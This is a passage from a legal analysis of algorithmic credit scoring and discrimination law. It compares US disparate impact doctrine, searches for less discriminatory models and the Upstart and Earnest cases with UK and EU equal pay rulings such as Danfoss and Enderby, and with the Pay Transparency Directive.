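The UK Supreme Court applied the test in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012). Mr Homer worked for the police as a legal adviser. When he was 61, his employer introduced a new top grade open only to people with a law degree, which he could not have finished part-time before he retired at 65. Lady Hale said that a rule must be an appropriate and reasonably necessary means to its aim, and that a tribunal must also weigh the aim's importance against the rule's effect on the disadvantaged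 group. The Court sent the case back for the tribunal to do this and to consider the employer's alternatives.

American disparate impact law largely lacks that weighing, as Gillis and colleagues point out. An American lender that proves a business need wins unless someone produces a better alternative, however large the disparity. A British lender could in principle lose even when no alternative exists, if the harm to women outweighs the model's value to the lender.

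### Is it enough that the model predicts default?

In the United States, an accurate forecast of default will usually satisfy the second step of the test. The law firm Relman Colfax spent three years reviewing Upstart, a lending platform that uses machine learning and data about applicants' education. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm thought that predicting default and early repayment would probably count as a legitimate interest, but noted that the law on this is unsettled. Early repayment costs a lender interest, so Upstart has a commercial reason to predict it. But someone who repays early is creditworthy, so a court that required a link to creditworthiness might reject the prediction of early repayment.

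In Britain, a lender cannot justify a model by its accuracy alone. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, and Sargeant and Magnusson quote a judgment that the mortgage market "could not survive" without it. An accurate model is an appropriate means to that aim. But the lender must also show that it reasonably needed this model, and that the benefit justifies the disadvantage to women. The Finnish tribunal likewise accepted the lender's aim but rejected its means.

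A claim that a model is accurate also needs checking. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is right 95% of the time but useless. Lenders therefore prefer measures of how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones. One is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Another is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap at any cut-off between the share of good borrowers who pass and the share of defaulters who pass.

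Both measures depend on repayment records. The dispute is about the people the lender refused, but these records exist only for the people it approved. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calls this the selective labels problem.

The defence is weakest when the model predicts the wrong thing. Suppose the lender counts anyone who falls three months behind as a defaulter. Among men with a certain profile, 12% fall behind and 11% never catch up. Among women with the same profile, 12% also fall behind, but only 7% never catch up, because some are on maternity leave and resume paying afterwards. The model correctly forecasts 12% for both groups, so a lender with a cut-off of 10% refuses both. But if the lender loses money only on loans that people never repay, the relevant risk for the women is 7%, which is below the cut-off.

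Sargeant and Magnusson argue that using a stand-in outcome may be discriminatory if its error differs between otherwise similar groups. Their example is a bank whose records are out of date or come from another country. In the maternity example, the lender has justified a forecast of late payment, which is not the need it relies on. Black and colleagues would require the lender to justify its definition of good performance as part of its defence. That seems right, since otherwise a lender could choose whichever definition made its existing model look indispensable.

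A lender has an even weaker defence if its model learned to copy loan officers. The model could reproduce their decisions perfectly, and that still wouldn't show that the people they refused would have defaulted.

### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Suppose that five men and five women apply for a loan, and that four of each would repay. One model approves the four men who would repay but only two of the four women who would, and refuses everyone else. Another approves three of those men and three of those women, and refuses everyone else. Both models are right about eight of the ten applicants, since each approves six people who would repay and refuses the two who would default. But the first approves twice as many men as women.

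If a model makes mistakes, another model can usually make the same number of mistakes about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Real credit models make many mistakes, so there are many ways to distribute them. Developers routinely produce such alternatives without trying, because a change in the sample of past loans, the treatment of missing answers or the random numbers that start the training can produce a model with nearly the same accuracy but different approvals.

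The hypothetical lender's developers could therefore find a second model that gives less weight to income and more to payment history. Suppose it has the same expected losses as the first and approves 560 men and 490 women.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Total | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 600 | 450 | 1,050 | 0.75 |
| Second model | 560 | 490 | 1,050 | 0.875 |

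If 50 of the 1,050 loans go bad under either model, the lender earns 1,000 × 1,000 − 50 × 9,000 = 550,000 with each, so it would struggle to argue that it needed the first. The second model still leaves a gap of seven percentage points, about three standard errors, so it does not end the disparate impact, but the law requires only that an alternative be less discriminatory. At least 40 men who would have got a loan under the first model would not get one under the second.

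### How a search works

The lender first needs to know or estimate the sex or race of the people in its records, which raises separate legal problems. It then chooses a measure of performance and decides how much worse than the existing model an alternative may perform. Its developers train many candidates, varying the inputs, the type of model and its settings. They discard those that perform too badly and rank the rest by disparity. Finally, they test the best candidate on loans not used in training or ranking, because its disparity may have been the smallest in one set of records partly by chance.

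Laufer and colleagues tried a simple version of this search on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict income. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the records, kept the model with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and measured its disparity again on another. They repeated this 2,000 times. On average, the disparity on the second set fell as the number of models grew, and performance did not get worse. But with more models to choose from, the chosen one was less likely to be truly the best of them.

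A developer can always train one more model, so a lender needs a reason to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule based on costs and benefits. If another model costs c to train and each unit of reduced disparity is worth b, the lender may stop once it expects the next model to reduce the disparity by no more than c/b. For example, if a model costs $1,000 and a percentage point is worth $10,000, the lender may stop when it expects an improvement of a tenth of a point or less. The lender cannot know the expected improvement, so the paper derives an upper limit on it from the results so far, one that holds with high probability. A lender could show that calculation to a court.

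In their tests on public credit and housing data, the improvement per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. These results cover only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a lender that stops after 60 runs may still have missed a much better model with different inputs. The lender also chooses b, and a lender that puts a low value on reducing disparity can stop almost at once, so a court would have to examine b as well.

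### Who has to find the alternative?

The American rules on proving whether a less discriminatory alternative exists have changed several times. Black and colleagues trace the history from *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), in which a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described finding an alternative as the plaintiff's task, and in 1989 it made that task harder in *Wards Cove*. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before that decision, but the law was unclear then too.

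Credit regulators were also inconsistent. In December 1994 the Federal Reserve proposed commentary that would let a lender justify a scoring system only if no less discriminatory alternative was available, but it withdrew the text six months later after lenders and others objected. In a 2013 rule, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) required plaintiffs to prove that such an alternative existed, reasoning that neither side should have to prove a negative. HUD proposed in January 2026 to rescind its current disparate-impact rule, which was still in force in mid-June, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026). States can allocate the burden of proof themselves, and New Jersey has its own rule.

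Black and colleagues, in an article that condenses their longer *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that the lender should have a duty to search for a less discriminatory model. A rejected applicant has neither the model nor the data, and probably could not pay for the work. The lender's developers already train and compare many models to find the most accurate one, so measuring disparity at the same time takes little extra work. They also argue that a model is not "necessary" if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.

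Under their proposal, a lender would have to prove, as part of its business necessity defence, that it had made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model. The plaintiff could still produce an alternative that the lender had missed. Whether the search was reasonable would depend on the size of the disparity, the lender's resources and good practice in the industry. A lender could not justify keeping its old model by pointing to money already spent on it. It would also have to make any improvement that paid for itself, such as collecting extra information that reduced both disparity and losses.

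The practical argument for the proposal is strong. The Upstart review took most of two years to identify an alternative, even with the company's cooperation, and by then Upstart had changed its model. The proposal has weaker support in current American law. Black and colleagues can cite a 2006 appeals court decision that treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden, but the 1991 Act and the 2013 housing rule both indicate that this burden falls on the plaintiff.

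British law is already closer to what they propose. Section 19 of the Equality Act requires the defendant to show that its rule is proportionate, so a lender shown the second model would have to explain why it still needed the first. A lender that had never searched for a less discriminatory model would not automatically lose. It could try to prove at trial that no such model would have worked, but it would have little evidence.

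### Objections to a duty to search

Some critics say the search would never end. Hays and colleagues quote a 2022 complaint on a financial services blog that nobody had proposed any "constraints or limits" on it. The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues partly answers this objection, as does work by Laufer and colleagues. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But they also show that a lender with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. If the law ignores trivial improvements, a lender that gets close enough faces little legal risk from the remaining gap.

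Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. A plaintiff who sues after two years can see how the model treated people who had not yet applied when the lender built it. Laufer and colleagues show how easily someone could abuse this. A rule that approves exactly those past borrowers who repaid, and every new applicant, has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, yet no lender could use it. More realistic models can have the same defect, because a sufficiently complex model can memorise its training data.

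They conclude that measured results alone cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm. A court should ask whether one could reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. They would judge whether a lender did wrong using only the data it had when it built the model, but would include later data when deciding which model it should use from now on. This seems fair to both sides, but it means that expert witnesses will argue about forecasts instead of comparing two scores.

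Lenders may also argue that a disparity is unavoidable if one group defaults more often. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is true only for extremely accurate models. Suppose 900 of 1,000 men and 800 of 1,000 women would repay. A perfect model approves only those people, which leaves a gap of ten percentage points between the approval rates of men and women. Refusing 100 of the men who would repay removes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. That rule approves 1,600 of the 1,700 people who would repay and no defaulters, so its KS statistic, the difference between those two approval rates, is 0.94. If a lender's model scores below 0.94, there is a rule with no gap that scores at least as well. One participant in the 2026 interviews by Black and colleagues gave the example of a model with a KS of 0.5.

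The proof shows that such a gap is not mathematically inevitable. It does not give the lender a usable model, because writing the rule requires already knowing who would repay. Whether a realistic alternative exists depends on the lender's data, and the search may yield only a small improvement.

People also disagree about what "less discriminatory" should mean. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) observes that traditional analysis considers only one notion of fairness, whether screening decisions are equal across groups. A model might approve women at a higher rate but predict their defaults less accurately, so that more of them get loans they cannot repay. The Upstart monitor dealt with this by refusing to recommend an alternative that was meaningfully less accurate for another protected group or that created a significant new disparity. These conditions are sensible, but each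 one reduces the number of models that qualify.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

The case for searching is easiest to accept if the alternative performs as well as the existing model. Black and colleagues say that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists. The Upstart monitor reports that in its experience some loss of performance is common, because developers had already chosen the existing model for scoring highest on that measure. The two views are compatible because Black and colleagues count models as equal if their performance differs by less than some tolerance. Few alternatives would qualify if that tolerance were zero.

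American authorities have not agreed on how much less effective or more costly a less discriminatory alternative can be. Some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". HUD said in 2020 that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some increase in cost would not rule one out. The CFPB went further in two settlements, with the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, over policies that let car dealers add to a loan's interest rate. In each case it identified three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the lender's interest revenue.

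In Britain, the Court of Appeal held in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely by the wish to avoid higher costs, but that a need to live within its means can be a legitimate aim. A lender would say that bad loans are more than an ordinary cost, because the purpose of a credit assessment is to avoid them. A court would probably accept this argument if defaults would rise substantially, and be more sceptical if the rise would be small.

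Small changes in accuracy can matter to a lender, though. Suppose a third model approves 530 men and 520 women, a ratio of 0.98, but 55 of the 1,050 loans go bad instead of 50. The share of borrowers who repay falls by less than half a percentage point, from 95.2% to 94.8%. Profit falls by 9%, from 550,000 to 500,000. Someone who looks only at the repayment rate will think the lender unreasonable for refusing the third model, but may think otherwise after seeing the fall in profit.

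Upstart and its monitor never resolved this question. The monitor had found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for a better model by trying different settings and combinations of inputs. It found an alternative that it thought Upstart could probably have used. (The monitor's report describes a selective search. Black and colleagues say it tried every possible subset of inputs, but even 30 inputs would mean over a billion models.)

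To decide whether the alternative performed well enough, the monitor estimated a likely range for the existing model's performance and accepted any alternative within it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. Suppose the existing model scores 70, with a likely range of 68 to 72, and the alternative scores 69. The monitor would accept the alternative. But if both models are tested on the same loans, an unusual batch affects both scores similarly, so the one-point difference might be known quite precisely. Upstart could then say that the alternative was definitely worse.

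Upstart seems to have the better method for deciding whether a difference exists. The monitor asks whether the difference matters to the business, which is closer to the legal question, but the range it uses is a poor way to answer it. The range shrinks as the amount of data grows, so a large lender would have to accept a smaller loss of performance than a small one, for no good reason. The monitor mentions a more convincing standard that some institutions already use, based on how far a model's performance can deteriorate before the lender stops using it. A lender that keeps using a model until its performance has deteriorated by 5% can hardly say that a 5% loss makes an alternative unusable.

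Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations. It agreed to look for alternatives whenever any group's adverse impact ratio falls below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 0.80. Under Upstart's threshold, the invented lender's second model, at 0.875, would prompt another search.

### Giving up the model

A less discriminatory alternative need not be another model. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that looking for a less discriminatory algorithm should not replace looking for other alternatives, which may include abandoning automated decisions. Black and colleagues agree that doing so will sometimes be the most effective remedy.

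A claimant who proposed replacing the model with loan officers would need evidence that they would treat women better and that the lender could meet its needs that way. Loan officers may well be more biased, and their time may cost more than the lender earns on a small loan. A partial change is easier to defend. The lender could keep the model but ask applicants just below the cut-off for bank statements, offer them a smaller loan or accept a guarantor. Simply lowering the cut-off would also raise the ratio of women's approvals to men's, but it would not serve the same aim because the lender would expect to lose money on the extra loans.

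### What American lenders actually do

The 2026 interviews by Black and colleagues show how this works in practice. The researchers contacted more than 100 people and interviewed 35, from dozens of organisations. The sample includes nobody from small institutions or state regulators, and participants may have described their own work favourably.

Most lenders begin by reviewing each input for an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and for close correlation with a protected characteristic. A former regulator described lists that sort variables into green (easy to defend), yellow (needing more analysis) and red (banned). Lenders then sort their models by risk. Models that approve or price loans get the closest examination, which usually includes adverse impact ratios or similar statistics.

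One institution compares its model's predictions with each group's past default rates. If the model does not widen the historical differences between groups, it considers the risk low. The institution is therefore treating accuracy as a complete defence, without considering whether a less discriminatory model is available.

Firms' searches vary widely. Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, where developers remove one input, retrain the model and see whether the disparity shrinks. This fails when inputs overlap, as income and rent did in the earlier example, and several participants considered it outdated. A few firms train thousands of candidates and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. At the other extreme, one lawyer said their bank often did not test models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change.

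A lender that finds a less discriminatory model may not use it. The compliance team gives advice, but business executives decide, and several firms accept no loss of performance. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another asked why firms let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

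A lawyer at one institution said it searched for alternatives and documented the results more to avoid an unpleasant examination by regulators than out of fear of a lawsuit. Participants also described the weakness of relying on examinations: some firms wanted a file that would satisfy an examiner more than a better model, and many tested only for race and sex because regulators seemed content with that.

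Examiners never told lenders exactly how to search for less discriminatory models. A CFPB official said in 2023 that lenders must look for them as part of their compliance testing, according to NCRC's *CFPB Puts Lenders & Fintechs on Notice*. Consumer Reports and Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on Obligation to Search for and Implement Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) urged the agency to put this expectation in a formal document. Instead, even before it amended Regulation B, the CFPB said that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. If lenders searched mainly because of examinations, the less committed ones will probably now search less.

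### Massachusetts and Earnest

State enforcement can fill part of the gap. On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state relied on its consumer protection statute and argued that violations of ECOA also violated it. Earnest denied the allegations.

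Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which sets out the settlement, says this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, and that it had designed another model at least partly to replicate arbitrary decisions from its refinancing business. Until 2018, staff could override the model at their discretion, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders.

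No court decided whether using the cohort default rate met a business need. The rate may well have helped to predict default, so Earnest could have defended its use on that ground. The state could have replied that the applicant's own income, debts and payment record would have predicted default equally well.

Earnest agreed to stop using the cohort default rate, school rankings and the green card rule. It must set up a team to oversee its algorithms and test its lending models every year, and again after events such as a new model or a credible employee complaint. It must keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters and test results, and report to the Attorney General annually for three years after an initial review.

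The settlement requires Earnest to retrain or otherwise modify its models as needed to comply with the law, but it does not expressly require a search for less discriminatory alternatives. It leaves open how hard Earnest must look for one. Earnest must also record the inputs, the prediction and the decision for every application, and whether each borrower repaid. An expert would need most of that information to build an alternative and compare it with Earnest's model.

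## What equal pay law adds: scoring jobs, opaque pay systems and the burden of proof

Massachusetts could make Earnest keep detailed records, but an applicant who sues alone may have little more than a refusal letter. Women who suspected they were underpaid had a similar problem in the 1980s, and the EU's Court of Justice responded by making employers with opaque pay systems prove they did not discriminate. Equal pay law also dealt with scoring systems long before lenders used machine learning, because many employers set wages by awarding points to jobs.

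### How an employer scores a job

Men and women often do different jobs, so a rule limited to identical work would let an employer underpay a whole occupation. EU law and the Equality Act therefore also require equal pay for work of equal value, meaning jobs that differ in content but make equal demands on the worker. The Act's examples of these demands are effort, skill and decision-making.

Employers usually compare jobs with a job evaluation scheme. Evaluators score the job itself, regardless of who does it. They choose several factors, score each job on every factor, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The total determines the job's pay grade.

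In 1974, consultants scored Washington State government jobs, giving each up to 280 points for knowledge and skills, 160 for accountability, 140 for mental demands and 20 for working conditions. Jobs held mostly by women paid about 20% less than jobs of comparable worth held mostly by men. A union sued under Title VII and lost on appeal in *AFSCME v. Washington* (1985), because the court held that the state could pay market rates and did not have to follow its own study. American federal law still has no general right to equal pay for work of equal value.

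The weights can determine the result. Suppose an employer scores two jobs from 1 to 5 on four factors and gives skill and responsibility a weight of 3 each.

| Job | Skill | Responsibility | Physical effort | Concentration | Total if effort has weight 3 and concentration 1 | Total if effort has weight 1 and concentration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 35 | 29 |
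| Payroll clerk | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 26 | 34 |

If most of the warehouse workers are men and most of the clerks are women, the choice of weights determines which sex earns more, even though the evaluators scored both jobs accurately.

A traditional credit scorecard has the same structure, but a lender can fit its weights to repayment records. Employers have no later outcome that shows what a job is worth, so they have to set the weights by judgement or fit them to existing pay, which risks copying any underpayment in it.

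Article 4 of the recast directive, as *Equal Pay* (2019) quotes it, requires a job classification system to use the same criteria for men and women. Under the Equality Act, a tribunal must accept an evaluation that rates the claimant's job below a man's, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the scheme is unreliable or discriminates because of sex. A scheme discriminates if the difference between the weights it gives to different demands cannot be justified on grounds unrelated to the worker's sex. The employer in the example might therefore have to explain why physical effort counts three times as much as concentration.

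An employer cannot avoid an equal value claim by not evaluating its jobs. British law once let a woman bring such a claim only if her employer had already evaluated the jobs. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1982), the Court of Justice held that member states must allow these claims even where no job classification system exists. Britain changed its law, and tribunals can now ask an independent expert to assess the jobs.

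### Heavy parcels at a German printing firm

Gisela Rummler packed parcels for the printing firm Dato-Druck. The industry's wage agreement sorted jobs into seven groups by the knowledge, concentration, muscular effort and responsibility they required. The firm paid her at group III, but she argued that she belonged in group IV because some of the parcels weighed more than 20 kilograms and were heavy work for her. The firm replied that the job put little strain on the muscles and belonged in group II. The German labour court asked whether a pay system could reward muscular effort at all, since men are on average stronger.

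In *Rummler v Dato-Druck* (1986), the Court of Justice held that a job evaluation scheme could reward strength if the job required it and the scheme as a whole did not discriminate. Brightmine's *Discriminatory job evaluation schemes* explains that a scheme may be unlawful if it leaves out criteria for which workers of each sex may show particular aptitude. The Court required such criteria only as far as the nature of the tasks permits. It also ruled out measuring effort by the average strength of either men or women.

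*Rummler* suggests a way to assess a credit model that uses an input favouring men, such as income. The lender may be able to defend the weight on income, but a court could also ask whether the model leaves out relevant information on which women do better, such as payment history. The analogy is limited because a lender has no reason to add an input that doesn't help to predict repayment, however well women score on it.

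### Danfoss: pay that nobody could trace

The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade, then added individual supplements for factors including "mobility", training and length of service. A union brought a case on behalf of two women, arguing that the system made it impossible for a woman to find out why a man doing the same work earned more, according to *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, a summary from the Czech government office (Úřad vlády ČR).

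A Danish arbitration board had rejected an earlier claim in 1985 because the union's figures covered too few people. The union then brought a new claim using the pay of 157 employees between 1982 and 1986, which showed an average gap of 6.85% in favour of men. The board asked the Court of Justice which side had to prove what.

The Court held in 1989 that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An employee who cannot trace how pay supplements were set can prove only the difference in average pay. Requiring more proof would leave her with no effective way to enforce her right to equal pay, and the 1975 directive obliged member states to provide one. To meet the burden, the employer would have to show how it had applied its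 pay criteria, which would make the system transparent.

The ruling matters most when the evidence leaves a court unsure whether the pay was discriminatory, because the employer then loses. The Court did not hold that opaque pay is unlawful in itself, or that a 6.85% gap amounts to discrimination.

It also considered what Danfoss would have to justify if the criteria systematically disadvantaged women:

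- If "mobility" meant adapting to variable hours and places of work, the employer had to show that this was important for the employee's specific tasks.
- If it meant the quality of the work, the employer could not justify it at all. The Court thought it inconceivable that women's work should generally be worse, so a systematic gap had to mean that the employer was misapplying the criterion.
- Training needed the same justification as adaptability.
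- Length of service needed no special justification, because experience generally helps people do their jobs better. The Court of Justice's Grand Chamber qualified this in *Cadman* (2006), so an employer must now justify it if a worker raises serious doubts about whether it suits the job.

Under the Court's reasoning about quality, an employer whose software consistently rated women's performance lower than men's could not defend the ratings by saying that the women's work was worse. That is a strong presumption, since the men and women in one department may differ by chance or because of how the employer recruited them. It seems more reasonable for a large workforce than for a small team.

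### Enderby: a gap without secrecy

Pamela Enderby, a senior speech therapist in the National Health Service, earned £10,106 a year in 1986, while a pharmacist at a comparable level earned £14,106. Almost all speech therapists were women, and most pharmacists at that level were men. The pay was not secret, each profession had negotiated its rates separately, and nobody had shown discrimination in either negotiation.

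In *Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), the Court of Justice assumed for the purposes of the case that the jobs were of equal value, and held that the employer still had to justify the difference in pay. Valid statistics establish a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer, if they show significantly lower pay in a job done almost exclusively by women than in an equally valuable one done mostly by men. National courts must check that the figures cover enough people and do not reflect chance or a short-term fluctuation.

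Separate bargaining did not justify the gap, because an employer could then avoid the equal pay rule by negotiating with each group separately. A shortage of pharmacists could justify only the part of the gap that it explained. If it explained £1,000 of the £4,000 gap, the employer would still have to justify the other £3,000. This approach would suit interest rates, where a lender might be able to justify only part of a difference, but it is harder to apply to a decision to grant or refuse a loan.

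The Court considered a case closer to pay by formula in *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri* (1995), about piece rates at a Danish pottery. It held that a difference in average earnings between two groups does not by itself establish discrimination under piecework, because one group may have produced more. But if nobody can identify what determined the rates, the employer may have to prove that the difference is not due to sex.

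### The rule spreads beyond pay

EU legislators turned these rulings into a general rule, first in 1997 for sex discrimination at work and then in the directives on race and on sex equality in services. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. The rule applies to credit decisions that fall within those directives.

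Britain's version of the burden-of-proof rule is section 136 of the Equality Act. If the facts would allow a court to find discrimination "in the absence of any other explanation", the court must do so unless the defendant proves that it did not discriminate.

Shifting the burden of proof can be hard. In *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a difference in sex and a difference in treatment are not enough on their own to shift it. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs at the company. Royal Mail did not call the decision-makers as witnesses, and he had no evidence about the race of the people they appointed. The UK Supreme Court held that he had not proved enough for the burden to shift. A tribunal may draw conclusions from an employer's silence, but it doesn't have to. A refused borrower who knows only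 her own result is in a similar position.

American law gives the claimant less help. In a disparate treatment case based on circumstantial evidence, the defendant only has to produce a reason, and the claimant must still persuade the court that the real reason was discriminatory. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved the employer's reasons for dismissing Hicks, a black supervisor, but still ruled against him. The Supreme Court held that disbelief permits a finding of discrimination but does not require one. If Hicks's evidence had shifted the burden of proof, a British tribunal would have had to find for him, because the employer would not have proved that its reason was non-discriminatory.

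### Would Danfoss apply to an opaque credit model?

The argument that it would has five steps:

1. The Court in *Danfoss* relied on the need for effective enforcement, which is not peculiar to wages.
2. The EU directives on race and on sex equality in services also require member states to provide remedies, and they shift the burden of proof once a claimant establishes enough facts.
3. An applicant refused by an opaque model knows the result but not how her details led to it. Danfoss's employees likewise knew what they earned but could not work out how the company had set their supplements.
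4. A difference between group averages is often the most that someone outside the lender can prove.
5. A lender with an opaque model and a significant gap between the approval rates of men and women should therefore have to prove that the model does not discriminate.

The first two steps are well supported, but the third depends on the model. A scorecard with published points is not opaque, and a lender could argue that the same is true of any model whose main inputs it discloses. That argument would probably fail if the lender only listed the inputs, because the union in *Danfoss* also knew the names of some of the criteria.

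Danfoss presumably knew why it had awarded each supplement, and ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), a law report, describes the criteria as known only to the employer. A lender may not understand its own model, and this difference favours the claimant. The lender could still rerun applications and test the results by group. If it could not answer the case even then, it seems fair that it should lose, since it chose the model.

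It is less obvious what the argument would add to existing law. Under *Essop*, a claimant with group statistics can already make the lender justify a rule, and she does not have to explain why the rule disadvantages women. *Danfoss* would help her more if she could not say which part of the model caused the gap, or if she suspected direct discrimination.

### Where credit differs from pay

Danfoss's figures covered people whom one company had employed and graded over several years, whereas a lender's figures cover whoever happens to apply. If an advertisement raised the number of low-income women among the invented lender's 1,000 female applicants from 600 to 800, the lender would approve 35% of women instead of 45%. The gap between men's and women's approval rates would grow by ten points, although the model had not changed.

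That is a reason to treat the figures with caution, but not to ignore them. A court can apply the checks from *Enderby* and ask whether there are enough applicants and whether the gap lasts. A lender that attributes the gap to an unusual group of applicants also has the records to prove it.

A harder obstacle to applying equal pay law to credit is that it compares people who do equal work. The women at Danfoss were in the same grades as the men, so a difference in pay needed explaining. Credit applicants with different incomes and debts are not comparable in that way. The closest equivalent of equal work is an equal risk of default, but that is what the model estimates, and the estimate is in dispute. Equal pay law avoids this circularity by letting an independent expert assess the jobs, but a court has no similar independent measure of default risk for applicants who never got a loan.

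The comparison with *Danfoss* is therefore strongest when a gap remains among applicants with similar finances. The invented lender has no such gap, so the women it refused would do better to bring an ordinary claim for indirect discrimination.

Applicants also cannot see group averages. The union could collect figures on 157 employees, but people refused by the same lender do not know each other. *Danfoss* shifts the burden only after someone has proved a gap, so it would not help a claimant who cannot prove one. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right under the discrimination directives to learn whom the employer had hired, though a complete refusal to disclose information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Data access rights may provide some of the missing information, and so may a regulator or an equality body with powers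 to investigate, like the Finnish Ombudsman.

These differences do not defeat the argument that a lender should have to explain an opaque model. But they suggest that a court would apply the ordinary burden of proof rules, treating secrecy as one of the facts, before extending *Danfoss* to credit.

### Routine audits under the Pay Transparency Directive

In 2023 the European Parliament and Council adopted Directive 2023/970, which aims to strengthen equal pay "through pay transparency and enforcement mechanisms". It gives employees the group averages that the union in *Danfoss* had to collect itself.

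Employers must tell job applicants the starting pay or its range, may not ask about their previous pay, and must make the criteria for setting pay easily accessible to staff. Workers can ask for the average pay of men and of women doing the same work or work of equal value. Employers with at least 250 workers must report their pay gaps every year, and those with 100 to 249 every three years. The first reports are due in June 2027 for employers with at least 150 workers and in 2031 for those with 100 to 149.

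The reports must break the gap down by category of worker, so they compare people whose work is the same or of equal value. An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if three conditions hold:

- average pay differs by at least 5% between men and women in some category
- the employer has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria
- the employer has not corrected it within six months of reporting

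The assessment has to identify the reasons for the difference and set out measures to deal with it.

The 5% figure determines when an employer must investigate. It is not a test of discrimination and would be a poor one. Suppose pay in a category varies with a standard deviation of 15%, for reasons unrelated to sex. With five men and five women, a gap of at least 5% in either direction would arise by chance about 60% of the time. With 500 of each, the same gap would be more than five standard errors from zero and almost certainly not due to chance. A low threshold makes sense for an audit because an employer with a good explanation can give it.

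The directive also goes further than *Danfoss*. The European Parliament's summary describes the usual shift in the burden of proof, but Article 18 adds a stricter rule. Unless the breach was minor and clearly unintentional, an employer that has not met its transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, even if the claimant has not shown an average pay gap.

Most member states have not yet put all this into national law, though the deadline was 7 June 2026. By 18 September only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so in full, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026), and the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against the others. Spain followed with a decree-law that took effect on 19 November (Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026)), and its Congress has since approved it (Qué!'s *El Congreso convalida la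 reforma laboral de transparencia* (2026)).

Progress is slow elsewhere. Ius Laboris' *EU Pay Transparency Directive transposition tracker* (2026) lists a Croatian draft published on 2 November and a Czech bill that passed its first reading in October. Austria has implemented the directive only for employees of the City of Vienna. L&E Global's *EU Pay Transparency* (2026) reported in July that France did not expect a parliamentary vote until shortly before its presidential election in spring 2027. Von Eisenhart Rothe's *Prien will EU-Richtlinie zu Lohntransparenz nachverhandeln* (2026) reports that Germany's minister for women, Karin Prien, wanted to renegotiate the directive because of the paperwork it creates.

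### When an algorithm sets the pay

The directive's duties apply whether a manager or a model sets pay. In the earlier pay example, a firm removed ethnicity from its model and the formula became 683 + 115x, where x is years of experience. Suppose the two groups are men and women instead. Men average 5.2 years and women 4, so the formula pays them about 1,281 and 1,143 on average. The gap is about 11%, more than twice the trigger.

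The firm would point to experience, which is normally a legitimate reason. But its original pay rule gave everyone 100 for each year of experience. The model gives 115 because it also treats experience as a partial proxy for being in the better-paid group. An assessment limited to whether experience is a neutral criterion would miss this, so the workers' representatives would need to ask whether a year of experience is worth 115.

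An employer that hides its formula would also struggle to show that the criteria are easily accessible. A lenient court might accept disclosure of the inputs without their weights, but staff could not work out from the inputs alone why their pay differs.

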